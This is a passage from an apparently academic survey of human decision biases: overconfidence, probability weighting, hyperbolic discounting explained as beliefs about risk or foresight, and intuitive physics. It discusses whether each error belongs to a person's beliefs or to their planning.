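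When two drivers had the same average mileage so far, the one who predicted 100 more miles for the next week was about 6 per cent less likely to quit. This is only a correlation, but it is what we would expect if drivers acted on the beliefs they reported.

It is strange that two years of weekly results did not correct the error. Hoffman and Burks explain it with a model in which drivers start out too optimistic and learn too slowly. Leaving out the gains from practice, a driver's expectation after $n$ weeks is a weighted average of his initial guess and his mean mileage so far. The weight on the initial guess is

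$$\frac{\tilde\sigma^2}{n\sigma_0^2 + \tilde\sigma^2}$$

Here $\sigma_0$ measures how much drivers differ in their true averages, and $\tilde\sigma$ is how much a driver *thinks* his own mileage varies by chance from week to week. Suppose $\sigma_0$ is 300 miles, the real weekly variation is 700, and a driver starts out 500 miles too optimistic. If he knows the real variation, his error falls to about 26 miles after 100 weeks. If he thinks the variation is three times as large, he dismisses most bad weeks as bad luck and is still 164 miles too optimistic after 100 weeks, about as far off as the real drivers were.

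In this explanation, one false belief keeps another from being corrected. But nobody told the drivers that their earlier predictions had been too high, so they also had to notice their errors themselves. When Hoffman and Burks told some drivers at the other company that truckers tend to be overconfident, those drivers' predictions fell somewhat, but the effect seemed to fade. A driver who forgot his bad weeks would learn just as slowly as one who attributed them to luck, and the study didn't test the drivers' memories.

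### Managers who misremember their results

Huffman, Raymond and Shvets (2022), in *Persistent Overconfidence and Biased Memory*, tested memory in a study of managers at a chain of food and drink stores who compete for bonuses every quarter. After each quarter, every manager receives a table with the full ranking and discusses it with a superior. The researchers offered 239 managers about 22 dollars each for correctly guessing which fifth of the next ranking they would be in. Of the guesses the researchers could check, 47 per cent were too high and 17 per cent too low.

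This alone doesn't prove the managers were overconfident. Suppose new managers consider every position equally likely and most of them then receive mildly encouraging news. Most could reasonably conclude that the top fifth is their single most likely result, although only a fifth of them will finish there. Huffman and colleagues therefore compared the guesses with statistical predictions from each manager's previous results. Among the 77 managers with long enough records, 48 per cent guessed higher than the prediction and 21 per cent lower.

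Experience didn't help. Managers with less than two years in the job guessed correctly 36 per cent of the time, compared with 35 per cent for those with more.

Huffman and colleagues also asked managers to recall their rank from a table they had received about two months earlier. Top performers remembered quite accurately, but the others made large errors, mostly in their own favour. Managers with flattering memories were especially likely to be overconfident about the next quarter. A model in which managers learn correctly from accurate memories could not account for their guesses, even if it allowed for private information. When the researchers added the memory errors, they could no longer reject the model. Fernbach and Walters (2021) report similar results from about 900 investors, who remembered their past returns as better than they were.

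The managers got frequent, clear feedback, but many remembered it inaccurately. This is strong evidence that their overconfidence is a false belief, and it suggests why the belief lasts. It doesn't show that bad memory causes overconfidence, because a wish to think well of oneself could distort both memory and confidence.

### When people know the odds

People with false beliefs may also weigh outcomes badly. Researchers can test for this by stating the odds, so that nobody has to guess them. In *Household Portfolio Underdiversification and Probability Weighting*, Dimmock, Kouwenberg and colleagues (2019) offered lotteries for real money to a representative sample of households. On average, people gave too much weight to unlikely extreme outcomes, a pattern called *probability weighting*. Those who did this more tended to diversify less and to choose shares that, like lottery tickets, offer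 a small chance of a very large gain. An observer who saw only the shares might conclude that these investors overrated their ability to pick winners. Dimmock and colleagues attribute the lottery choices to preferences rather than a poor grasp of probability.

Outside the laboratory, the two explanations are hard to separate. Barseghyan, Molinari and O'Donoghue (2013), in *The Nature of Risk Preferences*, found substantial distortions of probability in people's choices of insurance deductible (the part of a claim the customer pays). People may have given a small risk too much weight or believed it was larger than it is. If the only outcomes are a claim and no claim, a customer who knows the risk is 4 per cent but weighs it as if it were 20 per cent will make the same choices as one who believes it is 20 per cent.

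Probability weighting and mistaken beliefs about risk can imply different choices when there are more than two outcomes. *Distinguishing Probability Weighting from Risk Misperceptions in Field Data* (Barseghyan, Molinari and colleagues, 2013) uses the fact that, in the standard theory of probability weighting, an outcome's weight depends on its rank. Suppose a driver faces a 4 per cent chance of theft and a 4 per cent chance of a crash, never both. To weight an outcome, he takes the square root of the probability of doing at least that badly and subtracts the weight already given to worse outcomes. The worst outcome gets a weight of $\sqrt{0.04}$, or 20 per cent, and the next worst gets $\sqrt{0.08} - \sqrt{0.04}$, or about 8 per cent. If theft would cost him more than a crash, theft gets the 20 per cent. If he buys a policy that makes theft the cheaper of the two, its weight drops to about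 8 per cent. A driver who believes that theft has a 20 per cent chance would use that figure under either policy.

This gives modellers a test that doesn't rely on forecasts, but Barseghyan and colleagues illustrated it only with simulated data. The test also assumes that people's beliefs don't change with what is at stake, which would not be true of a wishful thinker.

Probability weighting also usually means giving too little weight to likely outcomes. A person who weighs outcomes this way will act as if they overrated their chances when success is unlikely and underrated them when it is likely. Moore and Healy found the same reversal in people's beliefs about their scores. So a modeller who sees someone attempt too many hard tasks and too few easy ones can't tell from those choices whether the person has distorted beliefs or weighs outcomes in a distorted way.

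### The dispute over riskless lotteries

People who know the odds of a gamble may still miscalculate what it is worth. Oprea (2024), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, asked people to value lotteries and riskless "mirrors" of them. As the research blog Data Colada explains, the mirror of a 10 per cent chance of 25 dollars pays 10 per cent of 25 dollars for certain. It is worth 2.50 dollars, but the description makes this hard to see. People showed the same apparent probability weighting for mirrors as for lotteries, often just as strongly. Those who misvalued the mirrors most also tended to show the strongest weighting with lotteries. If this is right, much of what looks like an attitude to risk is difficulty with the calculation, and belongs in the model's planner.

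In a comment on the paper, Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025) blame the design of the experiment. They found that 75 per cent of participants made at least one mistake on the comprehension questions. These participants chose a clearly worse option over a better one five to ten times as often as people in earlier studies. According to the comment, their answers explain why lotteries and mirrors were valued similarly. The other 25 per cent mostly valued the mirrors correctly.

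In his *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu* (2025), Oprea answers that the effect disappears only if one excludes everyone who made even one mistake and also looks only at the median. Among the 25 per cent of participants who remain, the effect is still there in the mean, and he considers the median a poor summary of these data. In a shorter response, he adds that his paper does not reject prospect theory, the standard description of how people choose between gambles, but concerns what that theory describes.

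An effect in the mean but not the median is hard to interpret. Someone who values the 2.50 mirror carelessly can undervalue it by at most 2.50 but overvalue it by as much as 22.50. Careless answers therefore tend to raise the average valuation for small percentages and lower it for large ones. This pattern looks like probability weighting even if nobody has a systematic bias.

The two sides also differ about where to put the mistake. If participants understood the mirrors but calculated badly, they made a planning error. If the instructions confused them into thinking the mirrors were lotteries, they had a false belief about the task. Either way, the experiment provides little evidence about why truck drivers overestimate how many miles they will drive, because it asked people to value stated amounts, not to predict their own performance.

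### Optimism because it is pleasant

Huffman and colleagues suggest that managers may hold on to flattering beliefs because they enjoy them. Brunnermeier, Papakonstantinou and Parker, in *Optimal Time-Inconsistent Beliefs*, base a theory of the planning fallacy on a similar idea. A person who thinks a task will be easy feels better now because they expect less work later, but they also do too little now and have to make up for it. In the theory, people hold the beliefs that best balance feeling better now against having to catch up later.

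A simplified version shows why some optimism is worthwhile. Suppose a job takes ten hours over two days, and the unpleasantness of each day's work is the square of the hours worked. Someone who knows this will work five hours each day, for a total unpleasantness of 25 + 25 = 50. Someone who expects the job to take nine hours will work 4.5 hours today and have to work 5.5 tomorrow, for a total of 50.5. The total rises by only 0.5, while the unpleasantness they expect tomorrow falls from 25 to 20.25, which makes today more pleasant. Someone who expects six hours will work three hours today and seven tomorrow, for a total of 58, which is 8 more than with an even split.

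The theory predicts that paying people to finish quickly will make them more optimistic, and that paying them for accurate predictions will make them less so. Both payments should also change how people spread out the work. The usual models of procrastination, by contrast, assume that people's beliefs are already accurate, so there would be no errors for a payment for accuracy to correct. Brunnermeier and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which both kinds of payment changed predictions as they expect.

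The results from truck drivers are evidence, though not strong evidence, against the idea that people are overconfident because they enjoy it. Hoffman and Burks argue that drivers who enjoyed their optimism should have given some of it up for money, and the payments had no significant effect. However, the results are compatible with the smaller payment reducing optimism by up to 131 miles, and drivers may value their optimism at more than 10 dollars a week.

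If Brunnermeier and colleagues are right, the planning fallacy is a false belief that changes with the person's incentives. A modeller would then have to learn the rule that produces the belief, as with the optimism formula.

### Which placement fits each error

The evidence favours treating overestimation as a false belief. Students and drivers made forecasts that were wrong on average, and the students were confident in theirs. Paying the drivers for accuracy did not remove the error. Probability weighting may add to the effect when success is unlikely, but it can't explain why a driver expects 500 miles too many. The students' delays are a partial exception. A false belief about when they would do the work explains what they promised, but a modeller would need something else to explain when they started, because the delay itself probably had another cause.

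Overplacement also looks like a false belief, but a less general one. Before each of Moore and Healy's quizzes, the students expected, on average, the same score for themselves as for someone else (5.36). The managers overrated themselves in a workplace where rank is a source of pride. A modeller should therefore not assume that people generally overrate their rank. Where rank doesn't affect the reward, the error may not affect behaviour.

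The evidence for overprecision also comes from people's beliefs, since the ranges they state are too narrow. Bad weighing is an unlikely cause, because people who give too much weight to unlikely extremes act as if the world were *less* certain than it is. The two faults could partly cancel out in someone's choices. Overprecision was present at every level of difficulty, which suggests a general fault in how people form beliefs rather than a separate mistake about each subject. It may therefore be the easiest of the three errors to generalize from one task to another, and a modeller could try to describe it with a single number for how much too narrow a person's ranges are.

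## Discounting: the human evidence

Truck drivers who expect to drive more miles than they do hold a false belief, and researchers can show this by comparing the drivers' predictions with their actual mileage a week later. Discounting seems to be a different kind of bias, because a discount factor seems to belong to a person's wants or, if it is lower than their own goals warrant, to their planner. But a discount factor can also be rewritten as a belief about the future, and some of the impatience researchers have measured does seem to come from what people believe.

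### A discount factor as a belief that everything will end

Suppose Fiona's own goals warrant a discount factor of 0.95 per step, but she acts on 0.8. Grace uses the right factor but believes that at each step there is a 15.8 per cent chance that everything ends and she gets nothing more. She multiplies the next step's rewards by 0.95 for the delay and by 0.842 for the chance that they come at all:

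$$0.95 \times (1 - 0.158) = 0.80$$

The two women therefore make the same choices. Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019) prove in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* that discounting by $\gamma$ gives every action the same value as not discounting but facing a $1-\gamma$ chance of dying at each step. Because the values are identical, Fiona and Grace would also make the same mistakes equally often if their choices were noisy.

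Grace, though, has to believe in a risk that is the same whatever she does and that would wipe out everything she cares about. The man with the tax return put off his paperwork when his discount factor was 0.5 instead of 0.9. For a belief to have the same effect, he would have to think there was a 44 per cent chance that tomorrow would bring him nothing, neither a refund nor an evening off, and few people believe that about an ordinary day.

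It is easier to doubt a particular promise. *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders* points out that a lender who fears that a borrower will default should charge more interest. This doesn't make the lender impatient. We could test for such doubts by having someone the person trusts hold the money for her. This guarantee should make her more patient if she prefers money now because she doubts the promise, but not if she just dislikes waiting.

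We could also ask a person how likely she thinks a delayed payment is to arrive. *A hyperbolic decay of subjective probability of obtaining delayed rewards* describes a strict version of the belief account, in which a delayed reward is worth its amount multiplied by the believed chance of getting it, with no allowance for a dislike of waiting. Suppose she is indifferent between 60 dollars now and 100 dollars in a year, and thinks the later payment has a 90 per cent chance of arriving. On this account the later payment should be worth 90 dollars to her, so doubt explains only 10 of the 40 dollars she is willing to give up.

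### How an uncertain risk gives the hyperbolic curve

In 1998 the evolutionary theorist Peter Sozou showed that beliefs about risk can also produce hyperbolic discounting. If a reward disappears at a known constant rate $\lambda$, called the *hazard rate*, the chance that it is still available after time $t$ is $e^{-\lambda t}$. That is ordinary discounting, with the same factor for every day of delay. Someone who doesn't know the rate has to average over the possibilities, where $p(\lambda)$ says how plausible she finds each one:

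$$s(t) = \int_0^\infty p(\lambda)\, e^{-\lambda t}\, d\lambda$$

Suppose she finds low rates more plausible than high ones, with $p(\lambda) = \frac{1}{k}e^{-\lambda/k}$, so that her average estimate is $k$. Then

$$s(t) = \frac{1}{k}\int_0^\infty e^{-\lambda(1/k + t)}\, d\lambda = \frac{1/k}{1/k + t} = \frac{1}{1+kt}$$

which is the hyperbolic curve. With $k = 1$ per day, it is the formula for the student who divided every reward by $1 + d$.

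A simpler case shows why the curve flattens. Suppose half of all promises are completely safe, and the other half have an even chance of failing each day. A promise of unknown type has a 75 per cent chance of surviving the first day. If it does, it has an 83 per cent chance of surviving the second, and after that a 90 per cent chance of surviving the third. The risky promises tend to fail early, so one that has lasted a while is probably safe. A person can therefore reasonably care a lot about a one-day delay starting now and very little about the same delay starting in a month.

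Death is a poor candidate for the risk in question. Halevy (2005), in *Diminishing Impatience*, notes that the risk of dying rises with age after childhood, which would make discount rates rise with delay instead of falling. He shows that learning about one's own frailty could in principle offset this. But the risk of a broken promise is a more natural explanation, especially for delays of days or weeks.

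The curve is also hard to use in a planner. Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting*, prove that with this belief about the hazard rate, an endless stream of steady rewards has infinite value. For one reward a day and $k = 1$, the value is $1 + \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + \dots$, which grows without limit. They avoid the problem by assuming a belief that makes high hazard rates more likely, and they describe a way to estimate someone's discount curve from a sequence of decisions. Since they treat the curve and the chance of survival as the same function, a modeller can't tell from the estimate whether the person is impatient or pessimistic about survival.

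### Why someone who learns does not change her mind

Hyperbolic discounting interests economists mainly because it can reverse a person's preferences. Sozou's explanation can account for a woman preferring 110 dollars in thirty-one days to 100 dollars in thirty, but not for her switching to the 100 dollars when the thirtieth day arrives.

If the promise has survived for $\tau$ days, she has learned that it is probably a safe one. By Bayes' rule, her average estimate of the hazard rate falls from $k$ to

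$$\frac{k}{1+k\tau}$$

and she should use this lower figure from then on. With $k = 1$, it is $1/31$ after thirty days.

| When she chooses | 100 dollars on day 30 | 110 dollars on day 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | 3.23 | 3.44 |
| Day 30, having updated her estimate | 100 | 106.56 |
| Day 30, still using $k = 1$ | 100 | 55 |

Updating multiplies both values by 31, so it cannot change which is larger. Only a woman who starts afresh each day, ignoring that the promise has survived so far, switches to the smaller payment. Halevy proves more generally that someone who updates correctly sticks to her plans if and only if her discounting for delay itself is exponential, whatever pattern the risk follows.

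*Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting*, by Dasgupta and Maskin, applies the same objection to a case like that of our man with the tax return. In February, most people would rather spend seven hours on their taxes on 1 April than eight hours on 15 April. As 1 April approaches, many want to put the work off. On Sozou's account, they should not want to. If anything, they should be even more resolved to do their taxes on time, because the taxes have not gone away.

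Dasgupta and Maskin conclude that "hyperbolic discounting" can mean two things. Someone asked today may be more patient about distant pairs of dates than about near ones, or she may change her mind about one pair of dates as they approach. The belief about hazards explains the first but not the second. Halevy adds that all the experiments he knew of had questioned people on a single occasion, and that researchers assumed the change of mind would follow. Much of the classic evidence for hyperbolic discounting therefore fits a careful learner as well as someone with a self-control problem. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to ask the same person about the same two dates on more than one occasion.

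### Waiting for something uncertain

A change of mind doesn't prove that someone has a self-control problem either. Dasgupta and Maskin offer an explanation based on uncertainty about *when* a reward will come. In their example, a blackbird can watch a raspberry bush or a blackberry bush, and crows may strip either at any time. Blackberries are more nourishing but usually ripen later. Either bush may ripen early, and that chance is part of its appeal.

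Suppose the raspberries are worth 10 and due in three days, and the blackberries are worth 11.2 and due in four. Each bush has a 20 per cent chance of ripening on each day before its due date, and each day carries a 20 per cent risk that crows take the fruit. At first the blackberries have an expected value of 6.21 and the raspberries 5.95, so the bird should watch the blackberries. If two days pass and nothing has ripened, the blackberries are worth 7.77 and the raspberries 8.00, so it should switch. The blackberries are now much less likely to ripen early, while the raspberries are certain to ripen tomorrow.

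A bird that switches in this way has made no mistake. But Dasgupta and Maskin think that evolution shaped animals' urges for situations like this one, and that the urges can mislead when the timing is unusual. If they are right, the bias is hard to place, because it began as a reasonable expectation about fruit, but a person can feel the urge without holding that expectation. Telling him the exact date of a payment might not weaken the urge at all, so in a model of that person, the urge belongs in the planner.

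According to Medical Xpress' *Quitting marshmallow test can be a rational decision* (2013), the psychologists Joseph McGuire and Joseph Kable apply a similar idea to people who start waiting for a reward and then give up, arguing that this can be rational when the timing of the reward is uncertain. In the marshmallow test, an adult offers a child one marshmallow now or two if the child waits until the adult comes back. Suppose the child thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that the adult will be back in five minutes and a 20 per cent chance that it will take an hour. The expected wait is 16 minutes. If the adult isn't back after five minutes, the child should expect to wait another 55. A child who would wait 16 minutes for a second marshmallow but not 55 should therefore start by waiting and then eat the first one. An observer who assumed that the child knew the length of the wait would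 interpret this as a failure of will.

Kidd, Palmeri and Aslin (2013), in *Rational snacking*, tested whether trust affects how long children wait in the marshmallow test. Before the test, an adult promised the children better art materials and either brought them or came back without them. According to the University of Rochester's *Delaying Gratification Depends as Much on Nurture as on Nature*, children who had met the reliable adult waited 12 minutes and 2 seconds on average, and nine of them lasted the full 15 minutes. Those who had met the unreliable adult waited 3 minutes and 2 seconds on average, and only one of 14 lasted the full time.

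A fixed difference in patience between children is unlikely to explain such a gap, because the researchers varied the adult's behaviour. The children who ate early may not have been biased, since they had good reason to doubt this adult. But the groups were small, and a broken promise can also upset a child or make them less willing to cooperate.

*Varieties of trust in preschoolers' learning and practical decisions* later found a smaller effect in the same direction. Children waited an average of 734 seconds out of a possible 900 in the baseline condition. After an adult had failed to keep commitments, they waited 535 seconds if the outcome had been bad and 394 if it had been good. Disappointment alone should have made children give up sooner after the bad outcome, so the pattern favours trust as the explanation, though the difference between these two groups could be chance. Four-year-olds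 also waited about three minutes longer than three-year-olds after adjustment for condition, so trust was not the only influence.

Children's trust in one another seems to matter too. In *Does promising facilitate children's delay of gratification in interdependent contexts?*, five- and six-year-olds whose reward depended partly on a partner waited longer when the partner promised to wait than when the partner sounded unsure. A discount factor estimated from any of these tests would partly reflect what the child thought of someone else.

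### Patient people who can't see far ahead

*Myopia and Discounting* (Gabaix and Laibson, 2017) describes people who judge a future event by imagining it, and who imagine it less accurately the further away it is. They therefore can't tell how good a future reward will be, though they don't discount the future or doubt that the reward will come.

Suppose an event at distance $t$ will really be worth $u$. The person's mental simulation gives a signal that is right on average but contains noise with variance $\sigma_\varepsilon^2 t$. They also know that events of this kind are worth $\mu$ on average, with variance $\sigma_u^2$. The best estimate combines the two:

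$$\text{estimate} = \mu + D(t)\,(\text{signal} - \mu), \qquad D(t) = \frac{1}{1+\alpha t}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{\sigma_\varepsilon^2}{\sigma_u^2}$$

If $\mu$ is zero, the average estimate is $D(t)u$, so people behave as though they discounted hyperbolically. Gabaix and Laibson imagine a "confused social scientist" who fits a discount function to these people's choices and recovers $D(t)$ exactly, although none of the people are impatient.

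Their example is a driver who sees a pothole ahead. She would lose 2 units of utility by swerving now and 4 by hitting it. But hitting most potholes loses her only about 1, and she can hardly see this one from far away, so $D$ is 0.1. On average she will expect to lose 1.3 by hitting it, so she drives straight on. We wouldn't conclude from this that she cares little about the next few seconds.

Unlike someone who learns about a hazard rate, these people reverse their preferences. With $\alpha = 1$ per day and $\mu = 0$, they would on average value two rewards truly worth 100 and 110 as in the first row of the table above from a month away, and as in the last row on the thirtieth day. Both rewards look vague at first. On the thirtieth day the smaller one is clear and the larger one is still a little vague, so they take the smaller.

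But they would not pay to prevent this. They expect to know more on the thirtieth day than they know now, so they think it would be foolish to commit themselves in advance. Gabaix and Laibson think this may explain why so few products sell commitment for its own sake. They cite experiments in which people showed only a weak wish to commit themselves and would pay little or nothing to do so. But naive hyperbolic discounters also refuse commitments, so we can't tell from a refusal whether someone has poor foresight or a temptation they don't recognise.

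Mildly pleasant events can distinguish uncertain forecasts from ordinary discounting, which shrinks a distant reward towards zero but never makes a small reward look bigger or a bad one look good. Suppose events of some kind are worth 1 on average and this one will be worth only 0.5. With $\alpha = 0.1$ per day, people will on average value it at 0.75 when it is ten days away and at 0.90 when it is forty days away, because their estimate gets closer to the average as the distance grows. An event that will be unpleasant, worth −1, seems neutral at ten days and pleasant beyond that. Someone who accepts an invitation for next spring and dreads it when it comes may have made this mistake.

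The theory also predicts that people should become more patient as their foresight improves, and Gabaix and Laibson review a good deal of evidence that they do. In one experiment, giving people an hour to think before they divided work between now and later lowered their measured discount rate by 16 percentage points. Telling older workers how their pensions would grow if they retired later raised the share still working a year afterwards by four percentage points. Monkeys behaved as if they discounted by 10 per cent *per second* when they faced an abstract choice on a screen, but showed hardly any discounting when the task resembled foraging. If the 10 per cent rate reflected a belief about risk, the monkeys would be giving a reward about a one in 600 chance of surviving for a minute, so it is more likely that they didn't understand the on-screen task.

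Alcohol and mental distraction also make people less patient, but this is weaker evidence because they could do so either by making people worse at foreseeing the future or by weakening self-control. Gabaix and Laibson don't claim to have replaced other explanations, and they expect ordinary impatience to operate alongside poor foresight.

They also cite studies in which people's discount rates in different areas of life were only weakly related. The theory predicts this, because a person's apparent discount factor depends on how well they can picture the future in each area.

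The people in Gabaix and Laibson's model plan correctly with what they know, so their discounting belongs with their beliefs. "False belief" isn't quite the right name for it, since a vague estimate can be the best one available. The estimate is also about how much they will enjoy an outcome, whereas a world model contains the probabilities of outcomes. A modeller can fit the estimate into a world model by treating a good trip and a bad trip as separate outcomes, with the traveller unsure which will occur.

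### One bias in two places

Naive and sophisticated people can discount in the same way and still behave differently. Suppose a walker divides the value of each reward by one plus the number of minutes until he gets it. A donut is worth 10 to him and is three minutes away. A meal at a vegetarian cafe is worth 18. The cafe is five minutes away if he walks past the donut shop, or six if he takes a detour to avoid it.

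At the start, the walker values the donut at 2.50 and the cafe at 3.00, so he prefers the cafe. At the door of the donut shop, he values the donut at 10 and the cafe, still two minutes away, at 6. A naive walker expects to keep preferring the cafe, so he takes the short route and ends up with a donut. A sophisticated walker foresees this change and takes the detour, which she values at 2.57, slightly more than the donut. If the detour took seven minutes, she would value it at only 2.25 and set out for a donut from the beginning, so her foresight would make her give in sooner than the naive walker.

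Evans and colleagues model this difference with one small change. When the naive walker predicts a later choice, he counts the delay from now, as if he would still see everything from today's distance. The sophisticated walker resets the delay to zero, which is how he will see the choice when he gets there. So the discounting belongs in the planner, but naivety is a false belief about what he himself will do. If a naive walker learned how he would choose, he would take the detour, though he would still discount as steeply as before. That improvement would show that one of his two faults, the naivety, was a misbelief.

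A walker may also end up at the donut shop because he didn't know that a nearer branch was open. When Evans and colleagues used their program to compare all the explanations together, false beliefs and plain preferences came out more probable than temptation, because temptation explains the walk only for a narrow range of preferences. With the numbers above, the cafe has to be worth more than 15 for the naive walker to set off towards it, and less than 30 for him to stop at the donut shop on the way. Not knowing about the nearer branch, by contrast, explains the walk for anyone who wanted a donut all along.

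People who wrote their own explanations for the walk ranked the possibilities in a similar way. So did 40 people who saw a walker take the long way round to the cafe, past a noodle shop that had closed. Many of them supposed that he had wanted noodles and hadn't known the shop was closed. In another test, 50 participants saw the same person choose donuts twice and the cafe once, by the long route. A model that assumes fixed preferences would infer that the person likes donuts better and treat the trip to the cafe as noise. Evans and colleagues' program gave a 59 per cent probability that the person really preferred the cafe, and 54 per cent of participants agreed. The margin of error was seven points, so participants may have been evenly split. Agreement with participants shows that the program's inferences somewhat resemble people's, but not that they are correct, because people can misread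 one another.

Çelikok, Oliehoek and Kaski (2022), in *Best-Response Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Bayes-adaptive POMDPs for Centaurs*, adapt the walk to a driverless car. The passenger has asked for the nearest vegan restaurant but will take the wheel if the car passes a donut shop. The car does better to propose a route that avoids the shop and is two steps longer, which the passenger may accept to save the trouble of driving. Çelikok and colleagues separate the passenger's beliefs about the streets from the rule for adding up rewards over time, and put the hyperbolic discounting in the rule. This makes sense if the passenger really is tempted. If the passenger instead believes, wrongly, that the vegan restaurant has closed, the detour only postpones the disagreement, because it doesn't correct that belief.

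### Gyms and transcription tasks

Economists have measured both halves of this bias. In *Paying Not to Go to the Gym*, DellaVigna and Malmendier (2006) followed 7,752 members of three American health clubs over three years. Members who chose a flat monthly fee of more than $70 went 4.3 times a month on average. They paid over $17 a visit, though a ten-visit pass would have cost them $10 a visit.

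A sophisticated person might choose the flat fee on purpose, since making each extra visit free encourages her future self to go. But this doesn't explain the pattern of cancellations. Members on monthly contracts paid extra to be able to cancel at any time, yet they were 17 per cent more likely to stay beyond a year than members who had committed to a year. Someone who knew that she would put off cancelling would have had little reason to pay for the option. DellaVigna and Malmendier's leading explanations are that members overestimated their future self-control or their future efficiency, both of which are misbeliefs about oneself. The two economists warn that a modeller who assumes accurate expectations will misread what these customers want, for instance by inferring that they dislike paying per visit.

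Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *An Experiment on Time Preference and Misprediction in Unpleasant Tasks*, measured temptation separately from the failure to expect it. Gym records can't separate the two because they don't contain forecasts for each member. Augenblick and Rabin asked 100 participants how many tedious transcription tasks they would do for various wages, sometimes immediately and sometimes on a later date. They also asked participants to predict what they would choose when the later date arrived.

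A common model of these results uses two numbers. The first, $\beta$, multiplies the value of everything that isn't happening now. The second, $\hat{\beta}$, is the $\beta$ that people *expect* to apply to their later choices. A fully sophisticated person has $\hat{\beta} = \beta$, and a fully naive one has $\hat{\beta} = 1$. We can estimate $\beta$ by comparing choices about immediate work with choices about later work, and $\hat{\beta}$ by comparing predictions with later choices. Participants chose 10 to 12 per cent fewer tasks when the work was immediate, which gave an estimate for $\beta$ of about 0.83. Judging by their predictions, they had little or no awareness of this tendency.

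So $\beta$ goes in the planner and $\hat{\beta}$ in the world model, and an experimenter who has people's forecasts as well as their choices can estimate each without assuming the other. The same division could explain why correcting students' forecasts didn't clearly change when they did their tutorial, since the forecasts would reflect $\hat{\beta}$ and the delay would come from $\beta$.

### Discounting when there is no delay

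All these explanations assume that people can work out what a delayed reward is worth to them. Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2023), in *Complexity and Time*, question this with a method like the one Oprea used for riskless lotteries. They asked people to value payments that arrive immediately but are first shrunk repeatedly, as ordinary discounting shrinks the value of a delayed reward. If 100 dollars shrinks by 4 per cent twelve times and you receive the result today, it is worth about 61 dollars, however patient or trusting you are.

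People made the same kinds of error with these payments as with real delays. They undervalued payments that had shrunk only a few times and didn't react enough to further shrinking, which produces a hyperbolic curve. People who made larger errors here tended to show more of the usual anomalies when the delays were real, as did people who were unsure of their answers or gave inconsistent ones.

Neither temptation nor a belief that the payment might never come can explain these errors, because there was nothing to wait for. If participants understood the task, they miscalculated, and the error belongs in the planner. The dispute over Oprea's lotteries is a reason for caution, since confused participants there could have produced much the same pattern. The result also covers only part of what is called discounting. A child with a marshmallow has no arithmetic to do, and Augenblick and Rabin's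 participants were less willing to do the same work at the same wage when it was due immediately. But many estimates of people's discount rates come from choices between sums of money on different dates, and the discounting in those estimates may be less steep if the experimenter does the arithmetic for the participants.

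## False beliefs about how things work: the human evidence

Enke, Graeber and Oprea told participants exactly how each payment would shrink, but the participants still misjudged what it was worth. An error that persists when someone knows the rules of a task probably comes from planning, while one that disappears once they learn the rules probably came from a false belief. Researchers have looked for both patterns in tasks ranging from predicting a marble's path to serving in professional tennis.

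### A marble in a curved tube

A marble that rolls out of a curved tube continues in a straight line, because nothing pushes it sideways any more. Around 1980, the psychologists Michael McCloskey, Alfonso Caramazza and Bert Green found that many students expected such objects to keep curving. Many of these students had taken physics courses. The Christian Science Monitor's *Naive physics* likened the students' answers to the medieval theory that a moving body carries an "impetus" that gradually runs out.

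This looks like a pure misbelief, but people may not use it when they deal with real objects. Kaiser, Proffitt and Anderson (1985), in *Judgments of natural and anomalous trajectories*, asked people to pick the natural path of an object leaving a curved tube. Adults did better when they saw the object moving than when they saw still pictures. *Different Physical Intuitions Between Tasks, Not Domains* proposes that people have several systems of knowledge about motion, some more accurate than others, and choose between them according to the task. People make surprising errors when they draw the path of something dropped from a moving aeroplane, but do much better at predicting how billiard balls will move.

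If this is right, a modeller can't assume that a belief measured in one task will guide behaviour in another. A driver may use one belief about ice on every trip and another when answering a written question about braking distances.

Another reply is that people know the right rules but apply them to uncertain observations, which they sensibly combine with what they already expect. *Intuitive physical reasoning about objects' masses transfers to a visuomotor decision task* describes this explanation. Suppose a ball rolling at 10 centimetres a second hits a resting ball a third as heavy. The heavy ball slows to 5 and the light one moves off at 15. By Newton's laws, the ratio of their masses is the light ball's new speed divided by the speed the heavy one lost, which is 15/5 = 3. An observer who sees the speeds only roughly should adjust her estimates towards what is typical. If the typical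 speed is 8 and she moves each estimate halfway towards it, she will use 9, 6.5 and 11.5, and get a ratio of 11.5/2.5 = 4.6.

This observer knows the correct law and reasons soundly, but she makes a systematic error because she is wrong about the current situation. A modeller who allows only for planning errors and misbeliefs about the dynamics will misclassify her mistake. The Lunar Lander players could also have made this kind of mistake, by misjudging the spacecraft's speed while understanding gravity.

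*Grounding Intuitive Physics in Perceptual Experience* contrasts an older view, that experience gives people an inaccurate picture of the physical world, with a newer one, that many of the early errors came from abstract and unrealistic tasks. *Invariant representations in abstract concept grounding* supports the newer view and describes people's predictions of moving objects as nearly optimal for most purposes. Uncertain perception explains errors about collisions better than errors about the tube, because a student looking at a diagram has no speeds to misjudge. The students probably did believe what they drew, but the belief may mainly affect how they answer problems on paper.

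### Learning with the wrong picture in mind

Enough feedback should correct a false belief. In *Mental Models and Learning*, Esponda, Vespa and Yuksel (2024) had participants complete 200 rounds of an estimation task. In each round, a computer drew one of 100 projects, of which 15 were successes and 85 failures, and ran a test that was right 80 per cent of the time. Participants stated how likely the project was to be a success if the test was positive and if it was negative, then saw whether the project was a success. A record of all earlier rounds stayed on the screen.

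On average, 12 of the 15 successes test positive, and so do 17 of the 85 failures. The chance of success is therefore 12/29, or 41 per cent, after a positive test and 4 per cent after a negative one. The researchers told 64 participants the two rates, 15 and 80 per cent, and told another 64 neither rate.

Of those who knew the rates, 56 per cent began by answering 80 and 20 per cent, ignoring how rare successes are, a mistake psychologists call *base-rate neglect*. Fewer than 5 per cent gave the right answers. Participants' average belief about a positive test started at 64 per cent. The table shows where it ended and the results of some variations on the experiment.

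| What participants received | Average belief after 200 rounds (correct: 41) |
|---|---|
| The rates | 54 |
| No rates | 46 |
| The rates, and a message after round one if their answers were wrong | 43 |
| The rates, and a running summary of past results | 44 |
| No rates, and a running summary | 41 |

People who knew the rates ended up further from the truth than people who had started with no information. The difference disappeared when the researchers excluded those who had begun with 80 and 20 per cent. Telling these participants only that their first answers were wrong removed most of the error, so they were able to learn.

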